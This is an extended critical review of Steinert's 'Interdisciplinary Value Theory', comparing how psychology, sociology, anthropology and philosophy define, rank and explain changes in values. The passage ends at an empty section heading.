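# Steffen Steinert's "Interdisciplinary Value Theory": how four disciplines understand values

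## The book and the meanings of "value"

Steffen Steinert's *Interdisciplinary Value Theory* (Palgrave Macmillan, 2023) is a 112-page introduction to value theory, the study of what makes things good or worthwhile and of the principles people use to judge them. It compares what psychologists, sociologists, anthropologists and philosophers mean by "value" and how they think values change. Steinert is an assistant professor in the ethics and philosophy section at Delft University of Technology, where he studies how values and emotions relate to technology.

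Steinert complains that researchers on values know too little of each other's work. He takes this diagnosis from the sociologists Steven Hitlin and Jane Allyn Piliavin, whose 2004 review of the field described the "balkanized nature of the research". He explains that researchers in each discipline ask different questions and so have developed different concepts. These concepts have long histories and a lot of jargon, and even introductory texts tend to be written for readers who already know the field. A psychologist has to read a good deal of anthropology before she learns that anthropologists mean something different by a "hierarchy" of values than she does.

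Steinert writes for that reader and assumes no background in any of the four disciplines. He gives only as much detail as a general understanding needs and says he isn't attempting a complete account. Three of the disciplines are not his own, so he asked people who work in them to read drafts. They included Shalom Schwartz and Gregory Maio in psychology, Hitlin and Nathalie Heinich in sociology, and Joel Robbins and Ton Otto in anthropology. All six appear in the book as authors of theories or surveys of the field. Their involvement is a reason to trust the summaries, though it may also have made the summaries more favorable to their work.

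The book has an introduction, a chapter on each of the four disciplines, and a final comparative chapter. Each discipline's chapter explains its main theories and ends with what its researchers have found or proposed about value change. The final chapter compares each of the six pairs of disciplines, looking for common ground and for ideas that one could borrow from the other. Steinert calls these comparisons tentative. He describes the book as a step towards a single interdisciplinary theory of value and, despite the title, does not offer one. He argues for the preparatory work, such as joint projects and a common vocabulary.

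### The Value Change project

The book came out of Value Change, a TU Delft project that ran from 2018 to 2023 and was funded by the European Research Council under grant 788321. The project's full title was "Design for changing values: a theory of value change in sociotechnical systems". In the project's usage, a sociotechnical system consists of technologies, the people who deal with them and the institutions around them. An electricity grid, taken together with its engineers, customers and regulator, is one example.

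The project started from a problem in engineering. Designers who follow approaches such as Value Sensitive Design try to build chosen values into a technology during its design. According to the project description on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, these approaches overlook the possibility that values may change after the system is in place. For example, engineers designed many of today's energy and transport systems before sustainability was a central value, and engineers now struggle to accommodate it.

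The project's progress report on CORDIS, *Design for changing values*, lists five objectives. The researchers wanted a notion of value that suits sociotechnical systems and leaves room for change, a classification of the kinds and mechanisms of value change, and an account of how such systems come to embody values. They also planned empirical studies of energy systems, artificial intelligence and robots, and better strategies for design. They wrote a white paper for designers and engineers, *How to deal with value change as a designer/engineer?* (2023). In an interview with Delft Design for Values (2019), Ibo van de Poel, a Delft philosopher whom Steinert thanks for comments on the book, said he would like systems flexible enough to change with the times, but asked whether there are values that nobody should alter.

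The book belongs with the first objective. According to CORDIS, the project's first line of research dealt with how the understanding of "value" differs between and within philosophy, sociology, psychology and anthropology, the same four disciplines Steinert covers. The researchers also held an international workshop on the subject, with 30 participants and 11 speakers from nine countries.

This background explains why every discipline gets a section on value change, even those without a theory of it. Steinert finds no full account of value change in anthropology and only one in philosophy, John Dewey's. The book leaves out the rest of the project's subject matter, including artificial intelligence and how to design a technology.

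### Economics, the missing discipline

The book has no chapter on economics, and Steinert does not explain why. The omission is noticeable because the word "value" has a history in economics. According to William Frankena's *Value and Valuation* (1967), an encyclopedia entry that Steinert uses in his introduction, "value" once meant the worth of a thing, mainly its economic worth, and economists were the first to extend the term and give it a technical meaning. German philosophers, among them Hermann Lotze and Friedrich Nietzsche, then used it in a much broader sense, and from philosophy it spread to psychology and the social sciences. Steinert's own history starts with Lotze and so omits the economists' earlier use.

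The book mentions economic ideas only in passing, usually through another scholar's argument. Steinert reports that the sociologist Talcott Parsons used values to set his discipline apart from economics. Economists modelled action as individuals calculating means to their ends, whereas Parsons held that a shared normative order also guides what people do. The political scientist Dennis Chong, whom Steinert places in the sociology chapter, by contrast uses economic reasoning. In his model, people respond to material and social incentives as well as to their existing dispositions, so a change in incentives can in time change their values. In the anthropology chapter, the economic idea is Karl Marx's labour theory, which holds that the value of a thing comes from the work that went into it. Terence Turner and David Graeber extend "work" to include activities such as childcare and education.

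Economics also appears in smaller ways. Max Weber treats the economy as one of several spheres of modern life, each with its own ultimate value, which for the economy is financial gain. Raymond Boudon wants to widen the rational choice model to include actions people perform because of their values. Michael Lambek argues that ethical and economic value have no common measure in a capitalist society. Economics serves in these cases as a contrast or as source material, and Steinert never sets out how economists themselves define value, for instance through prices or preferences.

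Other editors have chosen a different set of disciplines. Brosch and Sander's *From values to valuation* (2016) is a chapter in their *Handbook of Value*, whose subtitle lists economics, neuroscience, philosophy, psychology and sociology, but not anthropology. Steinert cites two chapters of the handbook, so he knew of a precedent for including economics. Leaving it out weakens his discussion of incommensurability, the question of whether different values lack a common unit of measurement. Economists routinely measure unlike things in money, and a reader would like to know how they defend doing so.

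### Four aspects of value

Steinert opens the introduction with four aspects of value, which he uses to justify his choice of disciplines. Value is personal because people's values are part of how they see themselves, and people use them to justify their actions. His example is a person who explains that eating meat is incompatible with her values. Value is social because families and institutions pass values on, and people then maintain them through their interactions. It is cultural because groups differ in what their members consider good, and because members express their commitments in shared forms such as rituals, totems and monuments. The fourth aspect covers conceptual and metaphysical questions, such as what the word "value" means and whether value exists apart from the people who value things.

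He then assigns the personal aspect to psychology, the social to sociology, the cultural to anthropology and the conceptual to philosophy. He says the aspects "(loosely)" correspond to the disciplines. Unfortunately, his abstract for the *Introduction* omits this necessary qualifier.

The later chapters contain many exceptions. The psychologist Geert Hofstede became famous for comparing the values of whole cultures. Parsons, a sociologist, suggested that we can understand ancient Greece through the value its people placed on the polis, and the Middle Ages through values related to the church. The anthropologist Clyde Kluckhohn's definition of a value appears word for word in both the sociology and the anthropology chapters.

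The conceptual also differs in kind from the personal, the social and the cultural, though Steinert does not remark on this. The last three are places to look for values, whether in a person, in dealings between people or in shared customs, and conceptual questions arise in all three. A psychologist who writes a questionnaire about values, for example, has already decided what counts as one, even if no philosopher was involved.

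### Worth, standards and valuing

Steinert uses the example of a film to distinguish the meanings of "value", and the example can be extended. Suppose a viewer leaves the cinema and says that the film has artistic value, that originality is one of her values, and that she values this film. The word has a different meaning in each remark.

In the first remark, "value" means the film's worth, either how good it is or what is good about it. Steinert calls this object value. The second remark is about a standard that the viewer uses to judge films and already held before she heard of this one. Steinert borrows the term "value-as-criterion" for this from Reinhard Pauls's *Concepts of value* (1990). In that study, Pauls wanted to interpret the references to "value" in New Zealand's Environment Act 1986, and thought this first required clarifying the philosophical assumptions behind the word. In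 the third remark, "value" is a verb for something the viewer does or feels.

Frankena's entry treats "value" in the singular, meaning worth, as an abstract noun. Steinert mistakenly credits him with the label "value as concrete noun" for the film's worth. Frankena's concrete noun is the one in "a value" or "her values", and it can refer either to what somebody thinks good or to what really is good. Frankena also has no separate heading for standards. On his account "her values" are the things the viewer considers good, while on Pauls's they are the standards she judges by. In practice these often coincide, since somebody who thinks originality is good will usually mark a film down for lacking it.

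Frankena noted that the verb "to value" is ambiguous too. Dewey distinguished valuing as prizing or holding dear from valuing as appraising, which involves reflection. A viewer who loves the film values it in the first sense. A critic who judges it by comparing it with the director's earlier work is valuing it in the second, and may feel no affection for it. To avoid such confusion, Frankena advised writers to use "value" and "valuation" only in their narrower senses, if at all, and to say "good" and "right" where they could.

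A less drastic remedy is to distinguish three terms: "value" in the singular for worth, "values" in the plural for the goals or principles that people judge by, and "valuing" for the act or attitude. Steinert distinguishes the singular from the plural in his psychology chapter, after a comment from Schwartz on the draft persuaded him to address the difference, but he does not always keep to this distinction. In the introduction he writes that psychology is more interested in value as valuation, whereas in the psychology chapter he says that most psychologists study values, meaning broad goals that people consider important. Holding such a goal differs from an act of valuing, even though someone who holds it will often value things in light of it.

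The film example shows that the three meanings of "value" can easily diverge. The viewer may treasure a clumsy, derivative film because she first saw it with her father, even though it fails her own standard. Two viewers may both prize originality and still disagree about how good a particular film is. And a person can call a film good without wanting to see it. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson makes this point with drugs. To call something a good drug is to praise it, but a person can do that without wanting to take it.

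Steinert asks an old question, whether something can have value if nobody ever values it. The question becomes clear once we separate these senses of "value". Imagine that a director finished a film, locked it in a vault before anyone else could see it, and died without ever caring for it. If "has value" just means that somebody values it, the film has no artistic value, but this only repeats the definition. If "value" means a standard, the question becomes whether there can be standards that nobody holds. The film presents a real problem only if "value" means worth, and worth is not defined as being valued.

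The problem is often easy to miss in ordinary speech. Frankena noticed that people who use "American values" to mean whatever Americans think is good covertly assume that nothing has objective value and that having value just means being valued by someone. That may be true, but it is a philosophical position that needs an argument.

Philosophers disagree about whether a thing can have value if nobody responds to it. Wilhelm Windelband, whom Steinert quotes, thought that things have value only for someone who responds to them: "Take away will and feeling and there is no such thing as value". On this view, the film in the vault has no value, at least until somebody sees it and cares about it. Objectivists reply that the film's value depends on its own qualities, which are the same whether or not anyone sees it. The fitting-attitude account explains value in terms of attitudes but does not require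 anyone to have them. It holds that a thing is valuable if its properties make it a fitting object of a favourable attitude, so the film may deserve admiration even if nobody ever admires it.

Windelband can accept every distinction between the three senses of "value" and still hold that worth depends on valuing, but he cannot derive this from the meaning of the word. Researchers can survey what filmgoers value without deciding whether he is right. But anyone who tells the filmgoers they are wrong about a film has to assume that its worth does not reduce to what they happen to value now.

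## What a value is in psychology, sociology, anthropology and philosophy

Most psychologists who study what people value leave aside whether those people are right. They treat a value as something a person holds, but they differ over what kind of thing it is. In 1973, the American social psychologist Milton Rokeach defined a value as an enduring belief that one mode of conduct or end state of existence is "personally or socially preferable" to its opposite. Steinert (2023) explains in *Psychology and Value*, the book's psychology chapter, that Rokeach counted 36 values and thought that everyone holds all of them. Half are "terminal" values, which are end states such as self-respect and pleasure, and half are "instrumental" values, which are ways of behaving such as politeness and courage.

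This definition alone hardly distinguishes one person from another. Almost anybody will agree that honesty is preferable to dishonesty, including people who lie whenever it suits them. Rokeach distinguished people by how much weight they give a value such as honesty in their decisions.

Shalom Schwartz, whose theory of values psychologists now use more than any other, kept the idea that values are beliefs but focused on goals. *Basic Human Values* defines values as "desirable, trans-situational goals" that people live by and that matter more to some people than to others. Trans-situational goals matter in many kinds of situation, so someone who values security may consider it both when she chooses a job and when she votes. Schwartz (2022) adds that people are seldom aware of their values in everyday decisions, and notice them mainly when an action would serve one value and harm another.

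Schwartz distinguishes values by their goals. For example, benevolence aims at the welfare of people one often meets, and universalism at the welfare of everyone and of nature. Steinert mistakenly writes that the goal of hedonism is excitement and novelty. In Schwartz's list, those are goals of stimulation, and hedonism aims at pleasure. Under Steinert's description, thrill-seeking would count as hedonism, and the pursuit of pleasure would have no category.

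Schwartz derived ten basic values from what people need as organisms, what they need to coordinate with others, and what groups need to survive. To see whether he had left anything out, researchers in 18 countries added survey items for values they thought might be missing, and assigned each item to one of the ten in advance. The new items correlated with the old ones as expected, and no eleventh value turned up. This is decent evidence that the list is complete, though the test could only detect values that the local researchers thought to add. Schwartz has since divided the ten values into 19 narrower ones.

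Under both Rokeach's definition and Schwartz's, two people can name the same value and mean different things by it. The psychologist Gregory Maio points out that people can all endorse loyalty but interpret it differently. One employee may think loyalty to her firm means keeping quiet about its mistakes, while another thinks it means reporting them. Maio therefore wants psychologists to study how people apply their values in concrete situations, as well as which abstract values they endorse.

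### Goals, attitudes and traits

Kurt Lewin, an earlier psychologist, denied that values are goals. He wrote that people do not try to "reach" fairness; it guides their behavior. In his view, nobody can fully realize a value, because values are ideals. People pursue concrete goals, and their values influence which goals they see. Someone who values loyalty will see a friend's request for help as a call for loyalty, while another person sees only an inconvenience.

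Steinert presents Lewin and Schwartz in the same chapter and does not remark on the conflict between them. Much of the conflict comes from their different uses of the word "goal". Lewin meant something a person can reach and be done with, whereas a person can pursue one of Schwartz's goals for a lifetime. Even so, Lewin's claim suits some of Schwartz's values better than others. For example, it suits fairness, which a person never finishes pursuing, better than pleasure, which a person can attain for a while.

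Attitudes are narrower than values, because an attitude concerns a particular object or situation. Rokeach described an attitude as a cluster of factual and evaluative beliefs about its object. Schwartz illustrates the relation between values and attitudes with the European Social Survey of 2002–3, in which more than 35,000 people filled in a values questionnaire and said how far they agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. People who prioritized tradition and conformity tended to disagree, and people who prioritized universalism or hedonism tended to agree. Their view on gay people's freedom is an attitude, while the same values would bear on many other questions. Oyserman also notes in *Values* (2015) that researchers readily speak of a group's values but seldom of its attitudes.

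A trait is a lasting tendency to think, feel or act in a certain way, whereas a value concerns what a person finds important. A timid man, for example, can value courage. People also cite their values, rather than their traits, to justify what they do. "I'm impatient" may explain why somebody left a meeting early, but it does not justify leaving. The distinction is less clear in Rokeach's list of values because, as Steinert observes, words such as "courageous" and "ambitious" also name virtues, which are traits of character.

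### Commitments, norms and preferences

Sociologists study how values enter social life. Max Weber thought they do so through people's commitments. In his view, people ascribe value to something only if it can be the content of a conscious judgment that seems to them to "demand validity" (quoted in Steinert 2023, *Sociology and Value*). He denied that such judgments rest on any objective value, and concluded that reason cannot establish that anyone should choose truth over beauty.

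Weber distinguished two forms of rationality in how people act on their commitments. A person acts with instrumental rationality when she treats things and other people as means to her ends or as obstacles to them. She acts with value rationality when she does something because she believes in its value for its own sake, "independently of its prospects of success". A pacifist who refuses to fight, knowing that his refusal will not shorten the war, acts with value rationality. If he refuses because prison is safer than the front, the same outward act is instrumentally rational.

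Talcott Parsons was more interested than Weber in the values people share. He defined values as conceptions of the desirable that guide choice, and thought that the members of a society internalize a limited set of them. These core values motivate people from within. They are also the basis for norms, and so help keep society in order. A norm specifies how people should act on a value in a given situation. For instance, a society may value its elders and have a norm that young people give up their seats to them.

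Most people's daily actions are only distantly connected to any ultimate value. Parsons's example is a coal miner, whose coal may eventually help to run a railway. He thought that institutions, by which he meant normative rules, connect such actions to ultimate values by specifying which immediate ends people may pursue and by what means. People obey these rules either because they accept their moral authority or out of self-interest, to win esteem or avoid punishment. The second motive is awkward for Parsons because it makes orderly behaviour weak evidence that people share any values.

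The sociologists Steven Hitlin and Jane Allyn Piliavin add that people tend to feel norms as pressure from outside, and values as motives of their own. Philosophers draw a related distinction between evaluative words such as "good", which are used to rate things, and deontic words such as "ought", which are used to direct action (Steinert 2023, *Philosophy and Value*). The distinction between norms and values is sound, but conformity, one of Schwartz's ten values, fits both sides of it. Schwartz defines conformity as the goal of not upsetting others or violating social norms, so a person who holds this value has made obedience to outside pressure one of her own aims.

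Raymond Boudon, a French sociologist who drew on Weber, distinguished values from preferences. For him, a value is a normative belief, such as the belief that democracy is good. People who hold this belief think they have strong reasons for it, so they expect others to agree and may be very troubled by a friend who prefers dictatorship. They don't expect others to share their preferences, such as a preference for tea over coffee.

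Boudon's test gives odd results when applied to Schwartz's list. Someone may organize his whole life around excitement without thinking that his neighbours should do the same. Schwartz would say he holds the value of stimulation, but Boudon would say he has only a strong preference. The test works best for moral and political values, which people do defend with reasons when they disagree, and less well for the personal ideals that make one life different from another.

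### The dispute over whether values explain action

All these definitions assume that values influence what people do, which some sociologists have doubted since the 1950s. Franz Adler argued in 1956 that action is the only part of a value that anyone can observe, and that sociologists may as well treat values and actions as identical. James Spates later argued that if researchers infer a value from behaviour, using the value to explain that behaviour is circular. For example, saying that a man gives to charity because he values generosity explains nothing if his giving is the only evidence that he values it.

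In *Culture in Action* (1986), Ann Swidler argued that culture affects conduct by giving people a "tool kit" of habits, skills and styles from which they construct ways of acting, rather than by supplying the ultimate values that people pursue. For example, a young man may share middle-class ambitions and still not know how to behave at an interview. In unsettled periods, she argued, explicit ideologies do govern action directly, although people's opportunities determine which ideologies last.

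Her theory doesn't explain why people with the same tools use them for different purposes. Values are an obvious possible explanation. In 2015 the sociologist Andrew Miles argued that values are a part of culture that can predict action, and that sociologists should put them back into their theories.

Martin and Lembo, in *On the Other Side of Values* (2020), drew the opposite conclusion and would replace "value" with "interest". They trace the concept's problems to Parsons, who used values to link abstract cultural imperatives to concrete patterns of behaviour. After his system fell apart, they argue, some sociologists went on treating values as abstract imperatives and others treated them as the behaviour patterns. According to Steinert, they also complain that "value" has become a placeholder for whatever causes behaviour.

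Whether replacing "value" with "interest" helps depends on how broadly "interest" is defined. Parsons mentions a general who fights in a religious war out of belief, not for pay. If "interest" means personal advantage, it explains why a mercenary fights but not why this general does. A definition that also includes an interest in doing God's will only renames the general's values. In *Ten proposals on values*, Heinich likewise objects to reducing values to hidden interests.

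Stephen Vaisey replied that Martin and Lembo had refuted Parsons but missed current research, and Steinert agrees. Vaisey's *Welcome to the Real World* (2021) uses the study of values as its main example of sociologists' failure to engage seriously with other disciplines. He has a point, because psychologists can answer the charge of circularity. They measure values with questionnaires, separately from the conduct they want to explain. Sagiv and Schwartz's *Personal Values Across Cultures* (2022) reviews evidence linking values measured this way to prejudice, political and environmental behaviour, and helping or harming others.

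The evidence supports the modest claim that values are one influence on behaviour among several. Barbalet, in *Values*, an encyclopedia entry, describes the correlation between values and behaviour as "indifferent". The European Social Survey's figures on gay rights compare people's answers with other answers, not with what they did. Schwartz himself says only that values influence action when they are relevant in the context and important to the person. That is plausible, but researchers must decide in advance which values are relevant. Otherwise they can excuse any failed prediction by saying that the value was not relevant. So Swidler and her successors have a strong case against values as the main cause of everything people do, but a much weaker one against the modest claim.

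### The desirable and the desired

The anthropologist Clyde Kluckhohn published his definition in 1951 in a volume Parsons co-edited, and the two men's ideas are similar. Kluckhohn defined a value as a conception of the desirable, "explicit or implicit, distinctive of an individual or characteristic of a group", that influences which of the available modes, means and ends of action people select.

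Kluckhohn chose the word "desirable" rather than "desired". If a smoker craves a cigarette but wishes she didn't, she desires it without finding it desirable. Values in this sense concern what people think they should want, in art as well as in morals.

But Kluckhohn also allowed for implicit values, which people hold without being able to put them into words. Researchers have to infer these from patterns of behaviour, which are a poor guide to whether people value something or merely want it. An anthropologist who knew only what a smoker buys would conclude that she values smoking, unless he also saw her hide the packet or heard her tell her children not to smoke.

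The French anthropologist Louis Dumont doubted that anyone can isolate people's values from their ideas of what the world is like. He thought that to speak of "values" is already to abstract from a whole that contains both, so he preferred the term "value-ideas". For example, he saw purity as the highest value in the Indian caste system, and nobody can value purity without some idea of what makes a person or thing pure. Steinert suggests that anthropologists could clarify the point with the philosophers' notion of a thick concept, which both describes and evaluates. "Brave" is a thick concept, whereas "good" is thin because it only evaluates.

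Thick concepts support Dumont up to a point, because they show that one word can both describe and evaluate. But people can often separate the description from the evaluation. Two veterans may agree that a soldier stayed at his post under fire and disagree about whether this was brave or stupid. Dumont's claim is more convincing as a warning about method. When researchers ask people in different countries how important tradition is to them, the answers also depend on what those people believe about their ancestors, and perhaps about the gods.

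### Fame on the island of Gawa

Other anthropologists study value in the singular and look for its source in human activity. David Graeber defined it as "the way people represent the importance of their own actions to themselves". People do this through a medium, such as money or heirlooms, but Graeber insisted that the medium is not the source of the value. They also do it with an audience in mind, made up of everyone whose opinion matters to them, and this audience may exist mostly in their imagination.

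He drew on Nancy Munn's fieldwork on Gawa, a small island off New Guinea, where she found that people prize fame above all. They build it through a chain of exchanges, trading things of low value, such as fruit, for things of higher value, such as canoes. With these they can eventually obtain lesser shells, which they trade for more prestigious ones. Munn called this value transformation. Eating the fruit ends the chain. Gawans therefore see a heavy body as a bad sign, because its owner has eaten food that could have been exchanged. Witchcraft can also destroy fame.

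The case fits Graeber's definition well. A prestigious shell shows its owner, and everyone who hears of it, how important his exchanges have been. If nobody else cared about shells, owning one would bring him no fame.

It fits less well with the labour theory that Graeber shared with Terence Turner. Turner held that the more labour goes into something, the more value it has. Yet Gawans put the same work into the fruit they eat as into the fruit they give away, and only the gift brings fame. Turner could answer that giving is labour too, since he counts childcare and education as labour. But then fame depends on which activities Gawans consider important rather than on the amount of work, and that is a question about their values in the plural. Graeber's account also relies on such values, because he says that an action has value only as part of a larger system of meaning.

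### Worth in philosophy

Munn could show that Gawans prize fame without deciding whether fame is worth having. Philosophers ask whether things are worth having, and they begin by distinguishing kinds of value. Something has final value if it is valuable whether or not it contributes to anything else, and human life is a common example. Something has instrumental value if it is useful for achieving something else, as a hammer is for making repairs. Some things, such as good health, have both.

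The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic value concerns where a thing's value comes from. G. E. Moore held that intrinsic value depends only on a thing's own nature. Extrinsic value depends on its relations to other things. The two distinctions differ because something valuable for its own sake does not necessarily owe that value to its own nature.

Shelly Kagan argued against this with the example of the pen that Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. The pen seems valuable for its own sake, not only as a writing tool. But its value comes from its history, which is a relation to other things, so an identical pen from the same shop would not have it. Kagan called this value "intrinsic", but in the terms used here it is final but extrinsic. A follower of Moore can reply that the pen is merely useful, for instance because it makes museum visitors think about emancipation.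 However, an undetected copy would do that equally well, and most people would still feel that the loss of the original mattered.

Steinert also recommends Rae Langton's use of these terms, in which "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" describe how things have value, and "final" and "instrumental" describe how people value them. This is tidy, but it makes final value a way of valuing things rather than a kind of value they have. A miser values his coins for their own sake even though their worth is only instrumental. Rokeach's terms can cause a similar confusion. He lists courage as an instrumental value because it is a way of behaving, but someone may think courage is good whether or not it leads to anything.

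Subjectivists and objectivists disagree about what makes anything valuable. Both agree that a thing's value depends on its other features, such as a film's plot or photography. Subjectivists hold that these features give a thing value only because somebody has an attitude towards them, such as love or desire. On their view, a person who calls the film good is stating a fact about her own state of mind, while objectivists say she is stating a fact about the film.

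Each position has a well-known difficulty. If one viewer's "it's good" and another's "it's bad" each report the speaker's feelings, both can be true and the viewers are not disagreeing, although they certainly seem to be. The objectivist can explain the disagreement, but has to say what sort of fact it is about and how anyone could discover that fact. Max Scheler thought that people perceive objective value through a special kind of feeling. Many realists today instead identify value with a natural property, such as being pleasant.

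The fitting-attitude account, which goes back to Franz Brentano, keeps the link between value and attitudes but adds a standard for those attitudes. In Brentano's version, to be good is to be worthy of love, where "love" covers any favourable attitude. This explains how somebody can love a bad film, since a film can be loved without being worthy of it. But the account depends on what "fitting" means. Philosophers have imagined a demon who threatens to torture people unless they admire a saucer of mud. The threat gives people an excellent reason to admire the mud but doesn't make the mud any better. Defenders therefore have to say which reasons make an attitude fitting, which is hard to do without already knowing what is good. The account also leaves open the older debate between subjectivists and objectivists, who can still disagree about where the standard of fittingness comes from.

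### Which definitions compete

Suppose a Gawan gives away a basket of fruit that he could have eaten. Schwartz would ask how important status and other people's welfare are to the giver, and Parsons would ask which norms of giving he has learned. Munn would trace where the fruit goes and how giving it away affects his fame. A philosopher might ask whether fame is worth going hungry for. The answers to these questions are compatible.

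The views that actually conflict are usually more closely related, and often come from the same discipline. Weber and Boudon contradict each other on whether people have good reasons for their ultimate values. Schwartz disagrees with Martin and Lembo about whether values help to explain conduct, and better studies could help answer that question. Such studies cannot decide between subjectivists and objectivists, who could agree on every fact about what people want and do and still disagree. The dispute between Boudon and Schwartz over the thrill-seeker is partly about how to use the word "value".

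Agreement between the disciplines can mislead too. Parsons, Kluckhohn and, in a 1999 paper, Schwartz all defined values as conceptions of the desirable. Parsons influenced Kluckhohn, and Schwartz cites Kluckhohn among the writers from whom he gathered the main features of values, so the three definitions are not fully independent. The phrase also sounds like the fitting-attitude account, but a conception of the desirable is somebody's idea of what merits desire, which Kluckhohn could have recorded accurately even if the idea was wrong.

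## Comparing the disciplines on how values are ranked and how they change

The book's last chapter, *A Bridge Between Disciplines* (Steinert, 2023), compares the disciplines in pairs and suggests what each could borrow from the other. Sociologists, for instance, want to know how a society maintains its values from one generation to the next, and psychologists could explain how individuals absorb them. In return, sociologists could tell psychologists more about institutions. Ranking and change come up in most of the six comparisons, so they are a good test of the method.

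### Ranking by importance

Steinert writes that psychologists and anthropologists broadly agree that values form a hierarchy, but warns that they mean different things by "hierarchy". For Rokeach, a person's hierarchy is how much weight she gives each value.

Rokeach assumed that every value ranks either above or below every other. Schwartz's theory allows ties, as he pointed out to Steinert. Under Rokeach's scheme, someone who cares equally about her safety and her independence has to put one of them first, so a researcher will record a preference she doesn't have.

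In Schwartz's survey, people rate each item from −1 ("opposed to my values") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). Researchers usually subtract the person's average rating from each answer, as Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues (2014) explain in *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions*. This corrects for people who rate everything as important. If a woman's average is 4 and she rates security at 6, her score for security is 2.

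Schwartz also arranged his ten values in a circle, according to how easily people can pursue them together. Security and tradition are close together because both involve order, self-restraint and reluctance to change. Hedonism is across from tradition. If a burglary makes a man more concerned about security, Schwartz would expect tradition to become more important to him too, and hedonism less. The man may start to care more about family customs and less about good food, although neither has anything to do with burglary. Schwartz thinks the circle is the same for everyone, but that people rank the values differently.

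Bardi, Lee and colleagues tested this in *The structure of intraindividual value change* (2009), using four studies that followed the same people over time. Compatible values tended to change in the same direction and conflicting values in opposite directions. Where researchers subtract each person's average rating from that person's ratings, part of this opposition is arithmetic, because the adjusted ratings always add up to zero and one can't rise unless another falls. But Schwartz's circle also predicts which values will fall, which the arithmetic doesn't determine.

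### The priest and the king

Dumont understood hierarchy differently, as a relation between opposites. He argued that one member of a pair is usually superior and contains the other, which he called encompassment. "Man", for example, is the opposite of "woman", but people have also used it for all human beings, including women.

In Dumont's account of the Indian caste system, purity encompasses power, so the priest ranks above the king. In politics the order reverses, and the priest must defer to the king. Steinert describes such domains as parallel, which is misleading, since Dumont wrote that the levels are themselves "hierarchized". If purity encompasses power, politics as a whole ranks below religion, and the king's precedence in politics does not make him the priest's equal overall.

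Schwartz's survey would capture little of this. If a priest rated purity at 7 and power at 3, a psychologist would learn that purity matters more to him, but not that he sees power as part of an order that purity defines, or that he would defer to the king on a political matter.

Steinert suggests that psychologists borrow the idea that each social domain has its own ranking. This is promising, but he does not mention that Schwartz's values are supposed to hold across situations, which is an obvious difficulty for this idea. A police officer who obeys orders all week and does as she pleases on Sunday may seem to have two rankings. Bardi and colleagues explain such a case more simply. An officer who values independence but has little room for it at work can pursue it through hobbies, so her ranking stays the same and only her opportunities differ. To show that the ranking itself reverses,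 psychologists would have to ask officers what matters to them in each domain as well as observe what they do.

Weber divided modern Western society into seven "value spheres": religion, the family, politics, the economy, science, art and erotic love. The ultimate value of science is truth based on evidence, and that of politics is domination backed by force. Each sphere's value is supposed to take priority over the others, and Weber thought reason could not settle the conflict. A scientist who publishes a finding that embarrasses her government may act rationally by the standards of science but irrationally by those of politics.

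Steinert proposes using Dumont's ideas to describe how Weber's spheres are organized. That could work within a single sphere, but the two theories conflict over how spheres relate to each other, because Dumont's domains fall under a paramount value and Weber denied that modern society has one. Both could be right about different societies. Weber thought the modern spheres arose from a particular history, above all the rise of Christianity, and Dumont's example is India. If so, merging the two theories would obscure the interesting difference between these societies.

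### Justice, beauty and a common measure

Philosophers face a version of Weber's problem. Jeremy Bentham, a value monist, held that only pleasure is fundamentally valuable, so he could compare any two options by how much pleasure they bring. Pluralists think there are several fundamental values, perhaps including justice and beauty, so they have to explain how people can choose between them. Values that are incommensurable in Steinert's sense have no common unit, but some comparisons between them are still possible. For example, most people would judge, without any common unit, that a wrongful execution is worse than an ugly bus shelter.

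Ruth Chang answers that people compare plural values using a "covering value" that includes them. For example, a town council that can afford either to restore a chapel or to offer free legal advice could ask which would do more for life in the town, a value that includes both beauty and justice. Critics, including Ole Martin Moen, reply that such solutions turn into monism. If the councillors rank both projects by their contribution to life in the town, that looks like the only value that counts.

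Steinert sides with the critics too quickly. For a monist, the chapel's beauty matters only because it contributes to something else. Chang, by contrast, can say that beauty is part of what makes life in the town good, and that a different choice would call for a different covering value. She still needs to explain how the councillors should weigh beauty against justice once they have agreed on the covering value, since otherwise "life in the town" may only restate their problem.

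One of Steinert's better suggestions is to connect Chang's idea with the work of the anthropologist Michael Lambek. Lambek thinks that people can compare values from the perspective of a "meta-value" but that meta-values have no common measure. If he is right, covering values let people compare some values but not meta-values. Pluralists could then resist the charge of monism, though they would have to accept that some conflicts have no answer.

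People can rate justice and beauty on the same scale in psychologists' surveys, but this does not help the councillors much. The scale measures how important each value is to the person answering. It gives no unit for how much beauty a restored chapel has or what that beauty is worth.

### Adapting to a new life or choosing one that fits

Psychologists have done most of the detailed research on how individuals' values change. Bardi and colleagues studied why people's values so often suit their circumstances. People might adapt their values to a new life, or choose a life that suits the values they already hold. To separate these explanations, the researchers followed three groups of people in Britain who had each chosen a major life change.

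The first group was 39 police recruits, who filled in Schwartz's survey in the second week of training and again nine months later. Bardi and colleagues compared them with 912 people of similar age from a representative British survey. The recruits already valued conformity and power more than the general population, and self-direction less. Nine months later, after they had worked alongside experienced officers and made arrests, these three values had not changed significantly. The sample was large enough to detect a medium-sized change, but perhaps not a small one.

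Individual recruits also changed in ways that the average did not show. Their initial scores for security were almost unrelated to their later scores, with a correlation of 0.12. Bardi and colleagues think that security may have become more important to some recruits and less important to others, because police officers protect the public but put themselves in danger.

The students showed much the same pattern. At the start of their degrees, 131 psychology students valued benevolence and universalism more than 65 business students did, and power less. Neither group's average on these values had changed significantly by the start of the third year. A separate sample of 107 prospective students already differed in the same way eight to eleven months before their courses began. There were some signs of change among students with particular plans. For example, psychology students considering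 a career in management tended to value power more than they had in their first year. But the researchers could not tell whether the plans had changed the values or the other way round.

The third group were Poles who had just moved to Britain, whom the researchers followed for about a year and a half. Their values also suited the new setting early on, but Bardi and colleagues found clearer evidence that they adapted afterwards. The researchers think this is because migration changes almost everything at once, including a person's language, job, friends and doctor. A police recruit, by contrast, usually keeps her home and friends. This fits an earlier finding by Bardi, Lee and colleagues that people's values changed more when they had been through more life-changing events.

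Steinert summarizes the 2014 paper as showing that people's values adapt to a new life situation. This fits the migrants, but the recruits and students mostly had suitable values from the start.

### Economic security and the end of communism

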